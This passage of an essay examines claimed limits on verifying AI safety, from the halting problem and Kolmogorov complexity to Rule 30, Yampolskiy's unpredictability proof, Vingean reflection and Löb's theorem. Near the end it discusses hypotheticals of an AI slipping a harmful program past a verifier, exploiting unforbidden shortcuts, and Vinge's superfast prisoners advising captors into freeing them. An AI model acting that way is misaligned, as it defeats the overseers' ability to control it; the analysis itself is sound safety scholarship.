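Another of Pérez-Acle's programs is designed to defeat a particular gatekeeper. It searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper cannot accept any such certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. So the search never ends, the safe stays closed, and the gatekeeper can never approve the program, even though it is safe. This argument proves that the program is safe if the gatekeeper is sound. A different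 verifier that includes this assumption could therefore approve the program, although there would be another safe program that this verifier could not approve.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% were unsafe. He then tried a test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if it has done nothing unsafe by then. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test wrongly approved 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

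For confidentiality, even tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle traced these errors to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two secrets, so the two outputs differ whenever the test stops.

He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". The evidence supports this for random strings of instructions, but useful software is not random. People deliberately write programs that run for months, and a fault may appear only after a long time. If an AI system were trying to get a harmful program past its gatekeeper, the adversarial case would be the one that matters.

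### A limit based on the length of descriptions

Munawar Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a different reason to think that verification must fail for complex behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record, so the record's complexity is about a million bits.

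Hasan represents one interaction with an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. He writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output obeys the policy. His theorem is that for any sound formal system, once the number *n* is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form for a given *n*, and print the *x* in that statement. This program needs some fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits. But it prints *x*, and the system has supposedly proved that no program that short can do so. This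 argument goes back to Gregory Chaitin's work in the 1970s.

Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because his proof never uses *P*(*x*). The system cannot prove that *x* is very complex, but it may still be able to prove that *x* complies. For example, suppose that the policy is to sort a list, and *x* records an input of a million random numbers and an output of the same numbers in order. Then *x* has very high complexity, but a simple program can check that the output is correct.

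Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That may be a good idea, but if his inference were right, this method would also fail for some complex outputs, because a fixed checker has to accept the proofs.

### How verification tools cope with undecidability

*Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) describes the usual way around the halting problem, which is to let a tool give a third answer, "unknown", as long as its definite answers are always right. The challenge is to keep "unknown" rare enough for the tool to be useful.

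A good tool can often succeed even where nobody can predict a program's course. In this loop, *x* and *y* start as whole numbers, and the user types whole numbers whenever the program requests them:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    if the user types 1 then
        x := x − 1;  y := a number the user types
    else
        y := y − 1
```

The user can make *y* as large as they like, so the starting values don't limit the number of passes. Turing's method of finding one whole-number quantity that falls on every pass doesn't work here. But after any series of passes, either *x* is lower than before, because the user typed 1 at least once, or *y* is lower, because they never did. Cook and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Frank Ramsey to show that this is enough to prove that the loop always ends. By that theorem, an endless run would contain an endless series of moments at which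 the same variable was lower each time, which is impossible for a positive whole number. A tool can find the facts about *x* and *y* separately, which makes the method practical for large programs.

Formal verification tools can do more than Alfonseca and colleagues suggest when they write that formal verification is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko reported in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* that their tool could handle more than 20,000 lines of code with nested loops and pointers, and they tried it on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. However, *Termination Analysis without the Tears* observes that widely applicable tools offer only weak guarantees about their own behavior, while those with strong guarantees work only in limited circumstances.

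Another approach is to use a language in which every program halts, such as one that allows only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they begin. Some halting programs cannot be written in such a language. We can number all the language's programs that take and return a whole number. The task of running program number *n* on the input *n* and adding 1 to the result always finishes, but no program in the language can do it, because the task's answer on input *n* is always 1 more than the answer program number *n* gives.

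Guaranteed halting doesn't make every other question decidable either. One could rewrite the Goldbach program to take one even number greater than 2, check whether it is the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it isn't. That program halts on every input, but proving that it never opens the safe still requires proving Goldbach's conjecture.

Many practical systems reject whatever they cannot verify. The Linux kernel, for example, lets users add small programs through a mechanism called eBPF, but admits only those that its verifier can prove safe. Pérez-Acle observes that such a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no program it must refuse, but does not have to classify every program correctly.

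Such lists can include most safe programs or leave many out. Pérez-Acle tried sound checking methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and they certified 98.2% of them for safety without a mistake. A cruder rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, excluded many more. It admitted 71.9% of his safe finite models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

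Rejecting unproved programs also protects against programs written to fool the verifier. If the verifier is sound, such a program can at worst get the answer "unknown", and the gatekeeper then refuses to run it. No harmful program gets through, although the gatekeeper also rejects some safe ones.

Programmers can often rewrite a rejected program to make it easier to verify. Doing this with a neural network is much harder, because training sets its weights to improve its scores, not to make proofs easy. A sound verifier might answer "unknown" to most of the questions people want to ask about a network. Whether it does depends on the network, the property and the tool, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's determines this in advance.

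## Finite machines and computations that must be run to be known

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about programs with no fixed limit on their memory or running time. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle an algorithm can decide whether one will ever halt or do something forbidden.

A bit is a unit of memory that holds 0 or 1, so a machine with *n* bits has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> different states. If the machine is deterministic and receives no input after it starts, it must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. It then repeats the same cycle forever, so it will never do anything it has not done by then. If the machine does receive inputs, a checker can work through every state it could reach by following every possible input from each one.

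For example, a three-bit machine can store a number from 0 to 7. Suppose it starts at 0, and at each step squares its number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. It goes through 0, 1, 2, 5, 2, 5 and so on. Once 2 has come up again, we know the machine will never reach 7.

This method soon becomes impractical. A machine with 300 bits of memory, which can store fewer than forty characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>64</sup> years to examine them all.

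But a proof can cover every state without checking them one by one. Suppose the 300-bit machine follows the same procedure but divides by 2<sup>300</sup> instead of 8. The square of any whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, so after every step the machine's number leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 5. It therefore never reaches 7, or any other number that leaves a remainder of 7. This two-line proof covers all 10<sup>90</sup> states. It relies on a pattern in the arithmetic, and it would also work for a machine with unlimited memory.

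### Checking a program against a time limit

Engineers often limit running time as well as memory. The Ethereum blockchain, for instance, limits the computation in every transaction. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within *T* steps by running it in isolation for *T* steps. One might hope that a checker could get the answer faster by reading the program.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that no checker can do much better in every case. For any checker, someone can write a program that, like CONTRARY in the proof about halting, runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of the answer. If the checker answers early enough for the program to act within *T* steps, its answer is wrong. So a checker that is always right must take so long on this program that the *T* steps run out before the program can act.

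The checker may run more slowly inside the program than alone, so the exact result allows for a constant factor. For large *T*, the checker must run for at least a certain fraction of *T* on the program, and this fraction depends on the checker but not on *T*.

Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against the program written to defeat it. One checker ran the program for the whole time limit and was right every time, because the program ran out of time before it could act. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

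The theorem applies only to checkers that give a correct "safe" or "unsafe" verdict for every program. A checker that may return "don't know" can be much faster, and it can still approve programs with short proofs, such as the one for the 300-bit machine.

### Building AI from parts that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a specification. It proposes that engineers instead build systems from a finite set of components, using a finite set of ways to combine them. They would prove that each component meets the specification and that each way of combining components preserves this property. They could then build infinitely many systems, all of which would meet the specification.

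Melo and colleagues would also require every AI system to halt. A standard neural network already halts each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is always *L* bits long, a checker can in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. For a black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels, there are more than 10<sup>120</sup> inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a check would be intractable, and they want designers to aim for limits such as 2<sup>80</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. At a billion billion steps per second, 2<sup>80</sup> steps would take two weeks.

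An AI agent runs its model in a loop, so it may run forever even though each pass through the model ends. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of passes solves this. The paper also suggests a reward that falls over time until continuing is never worthwhile, and presents this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. This guarantee is weaker than the counter's because it holds only if the system reliably maximises its reward, which someone would have to verify first.

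Halting is easy to preserve, since running one halting component after another gives a system that halts. Other properties are harder to preserve. A component that reads customers' records and a component that publishes text on a website may each be acceptable, but together they could publish the records. Melo and colleagues would have to exclude such combinations, and their examples are much simpler, such as a function that keeps a classifier's confidence score between 0 and 1. They also concede that a system that halts may not be aligned, which would require it to do what its designers intend. Halting only makes alignment decidable, and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, as the always-halting version of the Goldbach program shows.

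### A theorem about all finite structures

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that halting and finite memory do not provide the guarantee that advanced AI needs. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures.

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, such as a map of towns connected by one-way roads. For any one map, a checker can settle whether the sentence "Some town has no road out" is true by looking at each town in turn. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true of all finite structures, where the sentences use only basic logical terms such as "all", "some", "and" and "not".

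The proof relies on the halting problem. The complete record of a run that halts is a finite table, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a sentence describing a table in which the top row is the correct starting state, each later row follows from the one above by *T*'s instructions, and *T* has halted by the last row. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so its negation is true of all finite structures exactly when *T* runs for ever on *I*. A procedure that could confirm every such negation that is true of all finite structures could therefore confirm every case of a program running for ever, which is impossible.

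Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying a safety property across all possible finite hardware is undecidable. But he states in the same corollary that certifying any one fixed finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search. This concedes the main point to Melo and colleagues, since engineers usually want to verify a particular system on hardware they have chosen.

He argues that an AI system able to rewrite itself could end up in any finite configuration, so the guarantee should cover them all. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every sentence. For example, "If every road leads uphill, some town has no road out" is true of every finite map, because no road can lead uphill from the highest town. Whether a similar proof exists for a given AI system and safety property is a separate question, as it was with Rice's theorem.

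Gumbau Mezquita also argues, as do Melo and colleagues, that checking a single finite system can be infeasible. His example is chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast in every case. A verifier can still be sound and fast if it rejects some good programs, as the Linux kernel's verifier does.

### Systems that modify themselves

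A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. De Millo and colleagues made this complaint about programs that people edit, and Gumbau Mezquita asks what happens when a system edits itself. He supposes that a fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and that what the next version computes depends only on what the current one computes. The question is whether a program has a given property exactly when its next version does.

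He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every program if two conditions hold. The rule must remove the property from at least one program that has it, and a program that never gives any output must lack the property both before and after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem, because "being like one's next version" is a non-trivial property of what a program computes.

He then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known* to have the property will keep it. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. The property there is giving an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that gives an answer for input 0 at most. Every program that has the property loses it, so an algorithm that always replies "no" is correct. It is still undecidable which programs had the property to begin with.

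The claim is true for some other rules, however. Pérez-Acle uses, for a different purpose, a program that receives a number *n* and outputs 1 if *T* halts on *I* within *n* steps and 0 otherwise. This program is clearly safe, because it contains no instruction to open the safe. A rule could turn any program into one that runs the old program on *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and opens the safe if the output is ever 1. The next version is then safe exactly when *T* never halts on *I*. So no algorithm can decide, for every program known to be safe, whether it will still be safe after this change.

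Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion, that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, is too strong. For example, a spell-checker that adds a word to its dictionary every night never stops changing its behaviour. But if the update can write only to the dictionary, and no dictionary entry can make the program open the safe, no version will ever open it. The proof is by induction, as in Lamport's buffer example, but over versions instead of steps.

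He recognises that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, although the system then loses some of its capacity to improve itself. But if every permitted change provably preserves the property, one proof covers all future versions, without anyone having to predict which changes the system will make or in what order.

Designers could instead permit any change that comes with a proof that the new version meets the specification. A fixed program would check the proof before the new version could start. This would allow more kinds of improvement, but it would still block good changes that nobody can prove safe.

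Both approaches fail if the system can alter the checker or the list of permitted changes. They also help little when a system retrains its own neural network, because training can change all the network's weights at once. A proof that still held after retraining would probably have to rely on parts of the system outside the network.

Gumbau Mezquita doubts that any supervisor could do the checking. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI can observe its behaviour on only a limited set of inputs and may miss a violation on others. A supervisor strong enough to observe everything would also be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The first objection holds for supervisors that only run tests. But a proof checker works from the program's text, and a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as Hoare's short proof about division does. Checking a proof is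 also much easier than finding one, so the checker can be far simpler than the AI.

### Computational irreducibility

Besides Rice's theorem, Yampolskiy lists Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility as a limit on prediction. In Yampolskiy's summary, nobody can predict the complex behaviours of programs without running them. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* contrasts such a process with an idealised planet, for which a formula immediately gives the outcome of a million revolutions around its star.

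Computational irreducibility is largely a conjecture, although Yampolskiy counts it among well-established impossibility results. Israeli and Goldenfeld report in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most complex cellular automata are irreducible. Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem proves something similar, but for programs written to defeat a checker.

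The cellular automata that Wolfram studied most are rows of black and white cells, which all change at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, and Wolfram's favourite is Rule 30:

- If the cell on the left is white, a cell becomes black when it or the cell on its right is black.
- If the cell on the left is black, a cell becomes black only when it and the cell on its right are both white.

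In every other case the cell becomes white. Starting from a single black cell, shown here as #, the first few rows are:

```
step 0    . . . . # . . . .
step 1    . . . # # # . . .
step 2    . . # # . . # . .
step 3    . # # . # # # # .
step 4    # # . . # . . . #
```

The centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, and looks random from then on. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are black and 499,974,962 are white. He offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether the two colours are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the *n*th cell takes work at least proportional to *n*. The hobby site Elementary CA Zoo lists all three as unproven, so there may be a shortcut to the centre column, although nobody knows of one.

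Other facts about Rule 30 are easy to prove. After *t* steps, no black cell is more than *t* cells from the start. This is true at step 0, when the only black cell is the starting one. If it is true after *t* steps, then any cell more than *t* + 1 cells from the start is white, and so are both its neighbours, because all three are more than *t* cells away. The rule therefore keeps that cell white at the next step. So we know, without running anything, that the cell 1,000,001 places to the right of the start is white after a million steps.

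We can even predict some individual cells inside the pattern. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) notes that a cell at a fixed distance from the left end of the pattern eventually goes through a repeating cycle, because its colour depends only on the previous colours at that distance and nearer the end. The first *k* cells therefore behave like a machine with *k* bits, which must eventually repeat itself. From step 2 onwards, for example, every row begins black, black, white, and the fourth cell is white at even steps and black at odd ones, so it will be white after a million steps. This doesn't help with the centre column, because the centre gets further from the left end at every step.

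### Predictions at a coarser scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a more general way to predict complex automata. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour or symbol, and searched for a simpler rule that the blocks follow. Running the original automaton and then grouping the cells had to give exactly the same result as grouping them first and then running the simpler rule.

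Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, in which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. So any solid black region shrinks by one block at each end for every three steps of Rule 146, and we can work out when it will disappear. The smaller details remain as hard to predict as before.

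They found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules, though some of these versions are themselves complex. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none, and they did not know whether the obstacle was fundamental or a lack of computing power. They also had no proof that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row, was the only one of the 256 known to be irreducible when they wrote.

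Rule 110 also has a predictable coarse version, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial. It records only that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can never appear after the starting row. Five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row before, so anyone can confirm this by checking that none of the 128 possible colourings of those seven cells produces the sequence. The sequence's absence after the starting row is a safety property, even if the result is trivial as physics, and this small check proves it for every starting row and every later step.

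Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work as a demonstration of predictability. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from irreducibility. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), for example, claims to prove that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Even if that is correct, Rule 110 shows that such a system can have provable safety properties. The properties that matter for a real AI system may be much harder to prove, though. Some may resemble the balance of colours in Rule 30's centre column, which is easy to state but which nobody has proved.

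## Whether people can predict an agent more capable than themselves

Yampolskiy's own proof of step 2 doesn't depend on Turing's or Rice's theorem. It is about intelligence, so if it works, it applies even to a machine that has little memory and always halts. He applies his definition of unpredictability to a superintelligence and claims that nobody can predict its specific actions "precisely and consistently".

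The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument supposes that a person predicts a genius's decisions "precisely and consistently," which has to mean getting every decision exactly right, because guessing a few correctly wouldn't make the person a genius. Rejecting that supposition means only that the person gets at least one decision wrong, which is also true of someone who predicts 999 of every 1,000 correctly. Yampolskiy accepts something similar, writing that statistical prediction can still do better than chance and that he has identified a general limit on how well it can do.

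### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people can't predict a more capable agent began as a problem for fiction writers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about something similar to the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, opens with Vinge's account of this. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past the arrival of superhuman minds. Vinge was writing about the future of civilisation, which is much harder to foresee than one program's next move.

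Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to single agents. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 post that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

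Vinge's principle applies only when the domain is complicated and the person predicting has no help from a machine. Yampolskiy's proof lacks both conditions, and it has problems in cases where either one is not met.

### A weak player with a copy of the engine

A weak chess player can predict every move of a strong chess engine if the engine is deterministic. She installs the same engine on her laptop, sets it to search the same number of positions, and enters the position each time it is the engine's turn. Her copy then chooses the same moves as the original, although she could not have found the difficult ones herself and may not understand them. She can also make the same decisions as the engine, as Yampolskiy's proof requires, but few people would say that she is as good at chess, because she would lose to an ordinary club player without the laptop.

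Yampolskiy could reply that the laptop made the predictions, and that the player and the laptop together are not the weaker mind. Vinge would probably have agreed, since he listed close links between people and computers among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence and suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Even in 1993, he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

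This reply saves the proof but limits what it applies to. If "person" means someone without machines, the proof covers only unaided prediction, and verification is rarely unaided. The seL4 proof, for example, is 200,000 lines long and was checked by computer. If "person" includes people with any machine they like, then a superintelligence must be smarter than someone who owns a copy of it, and no program that people can copy and run meets that definition.

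In principle, the player could also do without the laptop. A reader commenting on Arbital's page asks whether somebody could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Even at one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The reader suggests that people may lack the machine's speed and not its competence. They would still get the answer far too late to use it.

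A copy also gives warning only if it runs on a faster computer than the original or the original waits for it. The chess player can't look beyond the opponent's next turn without guessing what the opponent will do. Similarly, an AI agent's next action may depend on a website's contents or a reply to an email, and a copy in a laboratory will behave the same way only if it receives the same inputs. The copy is a good counterexample to the claim that only an equal mind can predict a superior one. But watching it for a week can't show what the original will never do, so it can't replace a proof about the program.

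### Ruling out actions without predicting them

A proof that a chess program makes only legal moves rules out a great deal without predicting any move. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to choose one square to move from and another to move to, and only 20 of these are legal first moves for White. Someone with the proof can rule out the other 4,012 without knowing which of the 20 the program will pick.

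Yampolskiy's reasoning does not apply to this kind of knowledge. Suppose a person can prove that a superintelligence will never make an illegal chess move. The person still can't make the same decisions as the superintelligence, because the hard part of chess is choosing among the legal moves. There is therefore no contradiction, and no reason to think such a proof is impossible.

People can even prove that a program plays perfectly without being able to predict its moves. Consider a program that follows every line of play to the end of the game and then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The rules can limit the length of a game, so the proof can proceed by induction on the number of moves left:

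1. If the game is over, the program knows the result.
2. Otherwise, suppose that the program correctly works out the best guaranteed result from every position with fewer moves left. Each legal move leads to one of those positions.
3. On its own turn, the program picks the move that leads to the best of those results for itself. On the opponent's turn, it assumes the worst of them. Either way, it has the correct result for the present position.

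A beginner can follow this proof but would still lose every game against the program. Full chess has far too many positions for the program ever to finish, but computers have completed an equivalent search for all positions with seven pieces or fewer. The resulting tables contain wins that take hundreds of moves and no grandmaster could find unaided. The tables are a narrow example, but they show that people can verify a player much better than themselves.

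This works because chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning. Nobody has a comparable definition of acting well in the world, so nobody can state what a proof of perfect conduct would have to show. That is a serious obstacle, but it is separate from the problem of people being less intelligent than the system.

### Few options and many

Yampolskiy's proof does not specify what the superintelligence is deciding. Suppose it is playing tic-tac-toe, its opponent is about to complete a row, and it cannot win this turn. If it wants to avoid losing, it must take the one square that blocks the row, and a child can predict that it will. The proof therefore can't apply to every decision. At most, it shows that a superintelligence must make some decisions, in some domain, that people fail to predict.

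The same point limits the stronger idea, which Yampolskiy discusses, that humans cannot conceive of all the strategies available to an advanced system. *Strong uncontainability* concedes that this cannot hold in every domain, because formal tic-tac-toe leaves an agent no room for clever strategies.

*rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the places where the idea does apply. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions:

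- It has too many possibilities, arranged too irregularly, for people to search for all the best strategies.
- Its known workings do not let people easily set absolute limits on what can happen or what an agent can achieve.

The second condition matters more for verification. Chess as a formal game meets the first but largely fails the second, because the rules set absolute limits on what can happen on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice's confidence comes from knowing what the program is connected to, not from skill at chess.

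The entry on rich domains ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as a richer domain than formal Go. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that a program might find a way to use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A proof about a game does not cover everything that the physical machine running it can do.

An agent can surprise people with its strategies without being smarter than they are. Arbital suggests that a less competent system could surprise them by searching a part of the domain that people find difficult, and that this explains most anecdotes about AI programs surprising people. So people who build a system can't assume they will foresee its every action just because it is less capable than they are.

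### Surprising moves and predictable results

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their outcome. Arbital explains how this is possible with a hypothetical chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose that at every turn you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's.

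But you should expect RandomBlue and Deep Blue to get very different results. Suppose at each turn you give a total probability of 5% to moves that would lose the game. RandomBlue's chance of avoiding such moves for 40 turns is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them, because it examines where they lead. You could not have identified the losing moves yourself, or you would have given them a lower probability.

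The difference also affects how you should react to a move you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue makes it, it is probably a blunder, and you should expect to win sooner. The same move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, so you should expect the game to go worse for you.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. The usual formula is

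surprise = Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) × log<sub>2</sub> [*P*(*h* | *d*) / *P*(*h*)]

where *P*(*h*) is the probability that the observer gives to a hypothesis *h* beforehand, *P*(*h* | *d*) is the probability after observing *d*, and the sum is over all the hypotheses. The result is in bits.

For example, suppose that you think an unknown opponent is equally likely to be a master or a beginner. The opponent gives up its queen. In this position, a master would do so 30% of the time and a beginner 10% of the time. The probability that the opponent is a master rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the surprise is

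0.75 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

Now suppose you already knew the opponent was a master. The move had only a 30% chance, so you probably didn't predict it, but it doesn't change your beliefs about the opponent. Every ratio in the formula is 1, so the surprise is zero. Similarly, no roll of a die can surprise someone who is certain the die is fair, even though they can't predict the rolls.

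Bayesian surprise therefore measures how much an observer learns about a system, not how hard its actions are to predict, so it fits poorly with Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability. He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, because the agent's moves can be unsurprising even when the gap is enormous.

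Under Vingean uncertainty, people know something about a superior agent, but much less than they would with a proof. Deep Blue's final score against Kasparov was close, so nobody could reasonably have been certain beforehand that it would win. People are also predicting only that the agent will achieve its own goal. If Deep Blue had been pursuing something its developers would hate, their confidence in its ability would have been a reason for alarm.

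### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

The same problem arises when an AI system designs a more capable replacement or rewrites its own code. Vinge's principle implies that the system must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new system will do. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned similarly when they concluded that it would try to win, based on how it searched through possible games.

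Researchers have studied this with idealised agents that reason by formal proof. Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't list the successor's actions, but it can try to prove a statement about all of them:

for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe

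This is the meaning of Arbital's rule that a successor's actions should appear "only inside quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every". The statement has the same form as the condition that every execution of a program belongs to a property.

The successor takes an action only if it has proved from *T* that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is in fact safe, the first agent must also prove from *T* that whatever anyone can prove from *T* is true.

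A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far an agent can trust a successor's proofs. Let *T* be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the statement "if *X* is provable from *T*, then *X* is true" can be proved from *T*, then *X* itself can be proved from *T*. An agent that reasons from *T* and could prove this statement for every *X* could therefore also prove every *X*, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So a consistent agent can't prove that all of a successor's proofs reach true conclusions if the successor's axioms are as strong as its own. It may be able to trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation has to be weaker than the one before.

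Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed this obstacle in 2015 work on Vingean reflection. According to Arbital, research on such agents is slowly getting started.

Löb's theorem is a problem for trusting proofs that one hasn't seen. If the successor shows its proof that a particular action is safe, the first agent can check each line and accept the conclusion, because it now has a proof from its own axioms. The theorem also doesn't apply to guarantees that don't depend on the successor's reasoning. For example, a successor whose program can issue only commands from a fixed list will stay within that list, whatever it believes it has proved. But an agent limited to these two methods gives up some of the benefit of a smarter successor, since it can't let the successor decide for itself which new actions are safe.

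### Means that nobody thought to forbid

Somebody thought of each of the properties in these examples. A more worrying possibility is that a capable agent might reach its goal by means that nobody thought to forbid. *real is rich* lists some ways to win at chess against a human opponent, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching the pieces while they aren't looking, and sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if they cheated. A designer could forbid everything on the list and prove that the program never does any of it, but the program might still win in some other objectionable way.

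The designer may not recognise the method a more capable agent uses, even after seeing it. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Someone at that time who wanted to prevent the house from being cooled would not have thought to forbid air conditioners.

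Gaps in a list of forbidden actions matter more when an agent is searching for ways to reach its goal. Suppose there are 100 harmful shortcuts to some goal, and the designers have forbidden 99 of them. A program with a random fault would rarely take the last one. An agent that tries every shortcut it can think of will find 99 blocked and use the hundredth. A payroll program may also have an incomplete specification, but it doesn't search for the gaps.

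This is the strongest argument that superior intelligence threatens verification, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't cover it. The agent in this example meets its specification, so the verifier was right to approve it. But the assumption that meeting the specification is enough to prevent harm was wrong. People who cannot foresee an agent's strategies have less reason to believe that assumption, even though they can still prove that the agent meets the specification.

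One response is to specify what a system may do instead of what it may not. If someone proves that a program can only read one folder and write to another, they have ruled out every other file operation, including any that nobody has imagined. They don't need to know why the program might attempt them.

Even the actions on such a list of permissions may be enough to do harm. Vinge asks readers to imagine that they are prisoners in a house with limited access to outside information, and that their captors think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. A year for the prisoners would be about half a minute for the captors. The prisoners would break no rule about what may leave the house, because the captors asked for advice.

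Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines. This may well be true, and it would be a good reason to expect people not to use strict rules, but it doesn't show that people can't prove a machine obeys such rules.

### What remains predictable about a superior agent

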